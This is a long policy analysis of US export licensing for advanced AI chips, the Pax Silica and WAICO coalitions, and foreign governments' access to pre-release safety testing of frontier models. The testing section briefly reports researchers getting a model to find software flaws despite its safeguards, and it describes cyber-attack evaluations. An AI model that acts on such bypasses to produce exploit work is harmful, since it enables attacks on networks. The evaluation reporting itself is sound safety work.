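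The consequences of missing the deadline are vague. BIS refers only to "future export restrictions", and WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The Legal 500 adds that it is unclear what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no licence by day 90. Operators cannot control how quickly BIS works, so this uncertainty alone may lead them to drop Chinese customers.

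BIS also claims that some rental arrangements were illegal before the new rule. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" from China or another restricted country. According to BIS, this always included shipments to a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. If a data centre with 200 H100s rents 120 of them to a Shanghai company, that is only 1.9 million TPP, less than a sixth of the new threshold, but it is 60% of the chips. On BIS's reading, the supplier may have needed a licence even before the new rule.

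BIS has told companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats them as a retroactive ban. Companies can fairly argue from the 2009 opinion that they had reason to think renting was lawful, although the opinion was about the service itself and not the shipment of the chips.

### Direct sales to China

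China can still buy some advanced chips. A January 2026 rule lets BIS consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the B200 does not. This matches Bessent's statement that the H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence.

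The rule gives American customers priority over Chinese ones by limiting total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If American customers have received 600,000 units of a chip, China and Macau together can receive at most 300,000, or one-third of the combined total. Once American customers switch to a newer model, the limit on the old one stops rising, even if Chinese demand for it is still growing.

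The exporter must also show that factories will not divert capacity from chips for American users. A third-party laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users, so it cannot freely rent the chips to companies that are barred from buying them.

The January policy appears to remain in effect after the November rule. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the new rule keeps case-by-case review for certain lower-performance chips going to China, and the law firms' lists of what BIS repealed include the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule but not this policy. The 50% cap is one of the policy's conditions, so it probably still applies too, although A&O Shearman does not mention it.

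A Shanghai company that wants to buy a B200 faces a presumption of denial. Renting 500 of them from a data centre in Tokyo exceeds the threshold, but BIS reviews the application case by case. Renting is therefore still the easier route to the best chips on paper, though whether it is easier in practice depends on how many licences BIS grants.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied more widely than any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on advanced chips and on the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement with three levels of treatment. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without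 individual licences. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and the most sensitive could expect refusal.

Chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count against these limits. WilmerHale notes that this was more than twice the new threshold of 12,000,000. However, the new threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to restricted companies at any one time, rather than the chips a buyer receives in a year. A data centre with no such customers has no TPP limit under the new rule.

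BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The national caps therefore cannot explain how many chips any country has imported, although companies may have changed their plans in the four months before BIS abandoned the caps.

The present system is looser for most countries that would have had a cap. Poland, for example, was not among the 18 and is not one of the roughly 45 destinations that now need a licence. The effect on Malaysia is less clear. The Diffusion Rule would have given it a cap with a presumption of approval below it, while the new rule has neither. A Malaysian operator could get more chips than under the old rule or none, depending on how BIS decides its application.

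### Documented effects in Malaysia

Almost all the evidence of disruption so far comes from Malaysia. On 26 November The Rakyat Post reported that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to halt shipments of AI servers to the country. Regional cloud executives said that operators that are not American-owned had no instructions on how to apply for a licence. If this account is right, Malaysian companies lost access to new servers within a week, before BIS had refused any of them a licence. Nvidia itself decided to halt the shipments, presumably because a mistake would be expensive, and it could resume them once the procedure is clear.

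Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian utility and data centre company, fell 10.4% on the same day, while the main Malaysian index rose by more than 1.2%. The gap suggests investors expected real harm to the company. It doesn't show how much computing power Malaysia has lost, and share prices can recover quickly.

The figure for financing is larger but harder to attribute. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres. The article appeared on 13 November, and BIS did not release the rule until the 15th or 16th, so the published rule cannot have caused the halt. Lenders may have stopped deals because they expected new controls, and they may also have been reacting to the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected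 of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The two causes became harder to separate on 24 November, when the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's investment agency then had to tell data centres not to host or serve them. The shipment halt and the fall in YTL's shares came two days later. A Malaysian company might have lost a loan because of its location, its Chinese customers or a connection with Megaspeed, and only the first two relate to the new rule.

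Investment figures do not yet show the rule's effect. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion ($38.9 billion at the article's exchange rate) of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all its approved investment. That period ended seven weeks before the rule took effect, so the figures are only a baseline for later comparisons. A Johor property consultant told the newspaper that capital had become more selective but had not left. The Rakyat Post described RM385.7 billion of investment approved since 2021 as "at stake", but that total includes projects already built and projects for American companies, which the exemption protects.

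A future rise in Malaysian investment would not prove the rule harmless, since demand for data centres was already growing quickly before November. A better test would compare projects for American companies with projects for other operators in the same country over the same months. Brazil would also be a useful case, since the blacklisted Megaspeed companies are elsewhere, in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

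### What analysts expect

Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA the day after the announcement that he expected new projects to be delayed by months. He thought uncertainty was the more immediate problem, because lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, predicted that licences to serve Chinese customers would be hard to get. Both forecasts are plausible given what lenders had already done in Malaysia, but neither man had any licensing decisions to base his forecast on.

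Analysts who follow construction companies were calmer. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), Kenanga Investment Bank expected demand to remain strong but shift towards American customers and operators without links to China. RHB Investment Bank expected chip orders for projects already under way to remain largely intact for six to twelve months. These forecasts do not necessarily conflict with those of Hendrichs and Gilbert, because a builder gets paid whether the data centre belongs to Google or to a Malaysian company, while the Malaysian company cannot operate without chips. RHB made its forecast before the report that Nvidia had halted shipments, so it looks somewhat optimistic for operators that are not American.

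Wihardja argued that the rule could push Indonesia to pass a dedicated export control law and Thailand to apply the one it has, and that stronger controls would make Southeast Asia more attractive to investors. Singapore has begun talks with the United States on trusted access for companies in Singapore. BIS considers a country's export controls when it reviews applications, so a government that reforms its controls can reasonably hope for better treatment, though it has no guarantee.

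Hendrichs also distinguished between using computing power and hosting it. A bank in Kuala Lumpur can still rent from an American cloud provider, perhaps on chips a few kilometres away that arrived under the exemption. The bank's only disadvantage may be having fewer suppliers to choose from. A Malaysian telecoms company or research institute that wants to own its chips has to wait for a licence, and so does the government if it wants a national computing centre that no American company runs.

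## Membership of the American and Chinese coalitions

Singapore helped found Pax Silica in December 2025. Eleven months later, the United States made Singapore one of the five countries where most buyers need a licence for advanced chips. The licence requirement does not formally conflict with Singapore's membership, because Pax Silica's members never guaranteed each other chips.

### What Pax Silica's members agreed to

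NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the full founding declaration. The signatories' closest commitment to sharing computing power is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to try, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner. The Carnegie Endowment's (2026) analysis of India's accession called this a complete turn away from the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that it came with no licensing requirements so far. Members therefore faced no new hurdle, but they had no rule to cite if American officials refused them chips.

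The declaration requires little of its members in return. They intend to cooperate on screening investments and to coordinate how they keep sensitive technology away from "countries or entities of concern". They also seek to build only data centres and networks that such countries do not control. The declaration sets no fees, inspections or deadlines, and has no procedure for expelling members. An outsider therefore avoids few formal obligations. But a member that took the part about data centres seriously might have to give up cheap Chinese equipment, which could cost a poor country a good deal.

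The 35 signatories of the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity committed to policies that favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A state can sign this statement without joining Pax Silica, which had 25 signatories after Italy joined in July.

Governments have been fairly general about what they expect to gain. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions stronger supply chains, better coordination and new opportunities for European business. Kazakhstan's government was more specific. According to Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), it hoped for technology transfer, access to partners' markets, and investment in data centres and mineral processing. It offered minerals, energy and a location between Europe and Asia.

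### Benefits delivered so far

The clearest benefit of membership is money, but most of it is still planned. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the coalition, said at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance* that he had worked with colleagues to establish a Pax Silica fund. But in December Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described a $250 million fund as proposed, along with a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. It was unclear how the United States would finance either. Even if it paid the full $250 million, an equal split among 24 partners would give each about $10 million, a small part of the cost of a large data centre.

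Kazakhstan has the most impressive project. In June 2026, the month it joined, its AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer that works with Nvidia. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reports plans for 100,000 chips and a $10 billion investment at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with plenty of electricity. If Kazakhstan got this deal because it joined, it has already benefited greatly from membership.

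There is reason to doubt that, however. A $10 billion project presumably takes longer than a few weeks to negotiate, so talks probably began before Kazakhstan signed the declaration. Kazakhstan could also buy American chips before Pax Silica existed. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because the country was waiting for an American export licence. Local media reported the delay in December 2024, a year before the coalition launched. Kazakhstan's experience suggests that an outsider could get chips, though slowly.

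### The Philippine project

Joining may require more of a country that hosts a project. The Philippines has joined Pax Silica and is negotiating a separate legal framework for an industrial zone of about 1,600 hectares at New Clark City, north of Manila. According to Head Topics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026), the two governments had reportedly aimed to sign in November, during Donald Trump's visit for a regional summit. On 10 November the Philippine trade under-secretary Ceferino Rodolfo said they would not sign then because his government did not want to distract from the summit. He still expected an agreement by the end of 2026.

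In the negotiations, Philippine officials are expected to insist on a clause that preserves the country's sovereignty over the zone and denies diplomatic immunity to foreigners who work there. This suggests concern that a host could have to give up some control over the site. Farmers, indigenous communities and environmental groups oppose the project because they fear displacement and heavy use of energy and water. Rodolfo denied that their opposition had caused the delay and said no significant substantive issues remained.

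The zone would process minerals and make components for AI and semiconductors, but it would contain no data centres. The Philippines would therefore provide land, water and electricity in exchange for factories and jobs, and would still have to get its computing power elsewhere. That may be a good bargain, but it differs from the access to AI technology in the founding declaration. A member that hosts no such zone would keep those resources but go without the factories.

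### What WAICO offers

WAICO's stated aims have even less to do with chips. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists them as international cooperation, global governance, and the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan hopes membership will give it a voice in setting standards. The value of that voice is hard to estimate until WAICO has set some.

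Members have received some diplomatic attention. At the AI conference in Shanghai where China launched WAICO, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, stood beside Xi Jinping in the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. RUSI points out that officials settle photograph positions and speaking order in advance. Some governments value such recognition highly, although it does not help them train AI models.

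China also finances AI projects abroad, but countries can get this money without joining WAICO. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, found Chinese official grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the Korea Times. WAICO had only 38 members in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*), so at least 39 of the recipients were outside it. Chinese investment in Kazakhstan also reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, before WAICO existed. Chinese loans and investment are therefore mostly a benefit of good relations with China, which a country can have without joining.

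### The draft letter of August 2026

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and WAICO three weeks later. It was the only country known to have joined both, and this alarmed officials in Washington. According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), Reuters revealed on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement.

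The Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), quotes the draft as warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Under the draft, members of Pax Silica could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that countries "can't have it both ways". A country that also joined the Chinese framework would lose its place in the American coalition.

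There is no public record that the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send it or whether officials might change it first. The department refused to comment on a leaked document. By October, though, it was publicly taking a similar position, telling The Korea Times that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI.

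The October statement is looser than the draft, which would have excluded any country that belonged to the rival body. A country might now be able to keep its seat in Shanghai as long as it did little there. The difference may be accidental, but it would give Washington a convenient way to keep Kazakhstan, which has minerals that American companies want.

Kazakhstan was still in both coalitions on 22 October, according to RUSI, and no announcement of its expulsion or withdrawal has come to light since. Its data centre project also moved forward on 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, when Kazakhtelecom and its partners signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company to build the centre. The AI minister plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. So far, Kazakhstan has faced no visible penalty for belonging to both coalitions. The same may not hold for countries without important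 minerals, since the United States would lose less by excluding them.

If Washington enforced the condition, WAICO's members would have to leave it to join Pax Silica, so staying out of Pax Silica would let them keep whatever they valued in WAICO. For a Pax Silica member considering WAICO, the threat is losing shared investment opportunities and American goodwill. Reuters does not mention chips among the consequences.

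Despite the threat, other governments are still looking for a way into both coalitions. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country should be able to belong to both and choose the best system. Singapore was considering joining WAICO in October. WAICO's growth from 29 to 38 members is weak evidence of the threat's effect, because most of the month in which it grew came before the leak. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as the only overlap in October, so none of the nine new members was a Pax Silica signatory.

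### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today published the full declaration with the official introduction.

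Most of the declaration defines what the signatories want to protect. The first category is sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The introduction proposes five:

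- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The declaration contains no enforceable obligation, no penalty and no guarantee of access to chips. The signatories resolve to take only one specific action, establishing the working groups, and they set no date for it. The wording on access is weaker than in the founding declaration of December 2025. Members said then that they would endeavour to provide access, but in November they only recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies".

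The declaration also leaves each country's export controls unchanged. Its signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating on enforcement of their "respective policies", so the United States can require licences for exports to another signatory without breaching the declaration. If anything, a government that has agreed to help prevent illicit transfers will find it harder to object when the United States says it is preventing them.

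About fifteen Pax Silica members did not sign the agreement, including Kazakhstan, the Philippines and the EU. Kazakhstan's absence is weak evidence of a quiet demotion because so many other members were also absent. China objected to the agreement in general terms. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

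### Singapore and the licence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the licence rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release dated the day of the signing. The press release refers only to "third countries", but the rule itself, which BIS filed for public inspection the next day, names Singapore. Poor coordination within the American government may explain the timing, since Helberg's office at the State Department had organised the signing, while the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule.

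Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded on 17 November by saying that the government could facilitate American checks on companies in the city-state. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* adds that Wong was not especially worried about chips that Singapore-based companies resell abroad. He was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres, and said his government knew exactly how those data centres used them. He also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the offer had limits.

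Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, had raised "trusted access" with the US deputy secretary of state, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules, minister tells Semafor* (Stan, 2026). On 17 November she met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements to let Singapore's users keep their access to advanced American technology. The agreement came quickly, but they announced no exemption, and Singapore's companies still need licences.

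Singapore's case shows that membership does not guarantee access. This case alone does not establish whether membership improves a country's chances of getting access, because Singapore might have done worse as an outsider. Comparing Singapore with other countries helps a little.

### Eight countries compared

In the table, "case by case" means officials start with no presumption for or against the application. The exemption for American companies still applies in the five named countries. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed Pax Silica's members in June, which did not include Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Brazil among WAICO's founders.

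| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | US licence treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Founding member | Signed | Considering membership in October | Licence needed, case by case |
| UAE | Member | Signed | Not a member | Licence needed, presumption of approval; none for approved recipients and users |
| Israel | Founding member | Signed | Not a member | Not among the five named countries, but its chip designers cannot become "authorized" |
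| Kazakhstan | Member | Did not sign | Founding member | Licence needed, presumption of approval under the general rule for Group D:1 |
| Malaysia | Not a member | Did not sign | Not known to be a member | Licence needed, case by case |
| Thailand | Not a member | Did not sign | Not known to be a member | Licence needed, case by case |
| Indonesia | Not a member | Did not sign | Founding member | Licence needed, case by case |
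| Brazil | Not a member | Did not sign | Founding member | Licence needed, case by case |

Singapore and Malaysia are the most useful pair to compare because they are neighbours with large data centre industries, and the investigation of Megaspeed involves both. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and Malaysia does not, but companies from both countries face the same formal requirement when they order the same chips. The UAE signed the same declarations as Singapore but gets better terms.

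Kazakhstan's companies have needed licences for longer because the country is in Group D:1. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restored the licence requirements for that group. But applications for D:1 countries generally start from a presumption of approval. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both coalitions, therefore has an easier route to a licence, at least on paper, than Singapore, which was still only considering WAICO.

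Israeli chip designers face the factory controls even though their government has signed both Pax Silica declarations. Holland & Knight explains that designers can qualify as "authorized" only if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on one of two US lists, A:1 and A:5. Those lists are older than the coalition, and the United States did not add Israel to either when Israel joined.

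Staying outside the coalition does not necessarily bring a licence requirement either. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the absence of Canada and Mexico among the criticisms of the coalition's membership. Neither country is among the five. Canada attended the founding summit as a guest, but its companies can import advanced chips without the licence that Singaporean companies need.

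### Diversion as the explanation

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it chose the five countries because they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. That risk explains the choice of most of them better than coalition membership does. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore-based Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. The company denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found server racks missing their chips, and Malaysia is checking whether companies re-exported chips from there. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for re-exporting American goods to China.

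Singapore's trade figures also make diversion harder to detect. According to statistics from 2025, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Wong explains that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destination without entering the country. This can be legal, since companies often pay for goods through a regional office, but American officials can learn little from the buyer's address about where the chips are.

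Brazil fits this explanation less well, because none of the Megaspeed companies on the US blacklist is there. It might have attracted suspicion for political reasons, as a founder of WAICO. But WAICO membership cannot explain the whole list of countries, since it would not account for Singapore, and Malaysia and Thailand are not known to be members. The United States also left out Kazakhstan, whose dual membership had prompted the draft letter.

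Singapore's relationship with Washington may still have gained it some time. Stan relays a Semafor report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, repeatedly delayed naming Singapore and named it only after his department faced criticism. Nobody has said why he delayed. Pax Silica is one possible reason, but the roughly 6,000 American companies in Singapore would have given him a reason to hesitate even without the coalition.

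The next evidence will come from licensing decisions. If BIS approves more applications from Singapore than similar ones from Malaysia, Singapore's record of cooperation could explain the difference, though supporters of Pax Silica will probably credit membership. Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025, and Megaspeed underwent an on-site check with American involvement that June, six months before the coalition's launch. Malaysia could offer the same kind of checks without joining a coalition.

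## Governments outside shared model testing

Membership of the international testing network does not entitle its ten members to test any particular model. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks worldwide. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testing network's eight other members had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI told them, as non-members did.

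### How a government tests a model

Officials can usually pay for access to a model once it is on sale, but to test it before release they need the developer's agreement. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with five developers. It announced those with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. An outside government that pays for the public version does not get that version.

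Testers then design the tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item, and cyber ranges, in which it has to attack a simulated network in many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI has published a paper describing this range, so an outside government with enough skilled staff could build something similar.

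AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones range, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Ten full attempts would use a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million English words, to test one model on one range. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. A government without the model cannot repeat these runs, so it has to trust AISI's figures.

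With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% at the usual 95% confidence level. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts a month later, but a difference of that size could easily be luck. AISI also cautioned that its ranges have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended network. Outside governments can read these caveats in AISI's report, but the report does not include the full record of each attempt.

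Testers decide who sees their findings. The New York Times reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods, with exceptions for sensitive material such as datasets on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). An outside government can therefore expect to see the main results, but probably not the details that would most help an attacker or a defender.

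### The network's joint exercises

The network ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download.

The February 2025 exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Testers put harmful requests to two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The reliability of the automated graders also varied by language, so people still had to check the answers. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

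In July 2025 the same nine members published an exercise on agents, AI systems that plan a task and use tools to carry it out. The tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants used both downloadable and closed models on publicly available tasks, and focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best.

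These exercises gave participants practice and contacts, but no access to unreleased models. A non-member with similar staff could have repeated most of the work. The United States is on neither list of participants for 2025, even though it belongs to the network and its companies make most of the leading models.

The network also publishes its guidance openly. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members completed their first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The document explains how to set a test's objective, choose suitable tasks, draw out a model's best performance and keep useful records. Only members take part in the workshops, joint runs and drafting, though companies and civil society groups also attended the Seoul meeting. V in the cost formula is therefore small for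 this network.

### Who could test Mythos Preview

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a group of mainly American companies so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. AISI had the model early enough to publish results six days after the 7 April announcement. Anthropic gave it access voluntarily, since the institute has no regulatory power. In June, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI gets models early because developers respect it, and she named no agreement that entitles it to them (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

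Other European governments had much less information about the model. The Decoder reports that POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. The BSI had not been able to test the model. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, the European Commission tried for weeks to get access without success, although OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the Commission's AI Office. The EU belongs to the testing network, as do Germany and France, either directly or through the EU. Anthropic also reportedly turned down a request from a think tank affiliated with the government of China, which belongs to no such network with the United States.

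Access to Mythos Preview widened in June to around 200 organisations. Information Age, citing the Financial Times, reported that organisations in France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and several other countries would receive the model. Many of the new partners were businesses such as power and water suppliers, or companies that maintain widely used software. A Japanese utility that uses the model to find its own weaknesses gains some protection, but the Japanese government does not learn from this how dangerous the model is.

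### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

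The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but it named the models it tested, so others can check the claim.

No allied government or testing partner is known to have received an exemption. The ban covered nationals of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the United States for restricting access for both foreign safety institutes and allies in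 general.

It is less certain whether AISI itself lost access to the models during those weeks. The minister told the Lords on 16 June that they were unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether AISI could still test them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the US government had not published the order, so an unannounced exemption remains possible. The order also did not cover Anthropic's older models, so AISI may have been able to keep working with Mythos Preview.

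At first, American customers were little better off than foreign ones, because nobody could use either model. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to give its foreign partners access to Mythos 5. Most foreign customers were therefore less disadvantaged relative to Americans than 18 days of controls would suggest.

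Anthropic trained a new safeguard for Fable 5 after the order and says that CAISI, an American government tester, tested it. CAISI must therefore have had some form of access while the ban was in force, but no foreign institute is known to have had any.

The best-documented harm is commercial. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, SC Media UK reports, and some companies tried Chinese models instead. AISI had already tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, so the order came too late to stop its most important work. There is no public evidence that the suspension delayed a safety finding or left a government unprepared for an attack. The same order a month earlier might have done more damage, because AISI could not have tested the models before their release.

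### Late warning

Outside governments learned about Mythos Preview when the public did, from Anthropic's announcement and then from AISI's report. AISI also published its advice to organisations, which was mostly to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. A government could pass on that advice without having tested anything. Being outside probably delayed these governments by days or a few weeks, depending on when AISI received the model.

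Trends can take longer to become public. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months. It published the February figure in May and reported that two newer models had substantially exceeded both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would have grown by about 55% in those three months. British officials who saw the estimate in February had three more months to reconsider their plans, although it is unclear whether they changed anything because of it.

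No known attack on an outside country has been traced to a late warning about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports a sceptical argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is only weak reassurance, since victims may not know which tools their attackers used. Still, the claim that outsiders have already suffered serious harm lacks evidence.

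### Weak testing capacity

AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. The funding figures may not cover the same period, but The New York Times describes the British institute as larger and better funded. Most governments have nothing comparable, which is likely to harm them more than being outside the network does. Without their own testers, they cannot judge a developer's claims or make good use of a model that someone offers them.

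Joining the network would help only a little. A new member could learn from AISI's mistakes and compare results with its peers, but it would still have to hire staff and pay for computing time. China and India have set up AI safety institutes without belonging to the network. The published guidance also includes advice for poorer institutes. France's institute, for example, advises testers with little money to start by asking what decision the test will inform, and to run cheap tests before expensive ones.

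The EU's experience with Mythos shows that an offer of access may not be enough for a government to start testing quickly. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in early June, but the two sides still had to settle how ENISA would use it securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American order arrived within days, and ENISA did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. The order accounts for less than three weeks of the delay, so much of it probably came from negotiating the arrangements. A government that already had a secure facility and standard terms could presumably have started sooner.

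### Influence over testing standards

The network's members wrote its best-practice document, and outsiders had no vote on it. The document builds mainly on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, so a small member may have had less influence on it than membership suggests.

The guidance is voluntary, which limits what outsiders lose. A government that dislikes it can test models another way. Outsiders would lose more if regulators or large buyers began to require tests that follow the network's methods, because companies in outside countries would then have to meet standards their governments had no part in writing. No regulator is known to require such tests yet.

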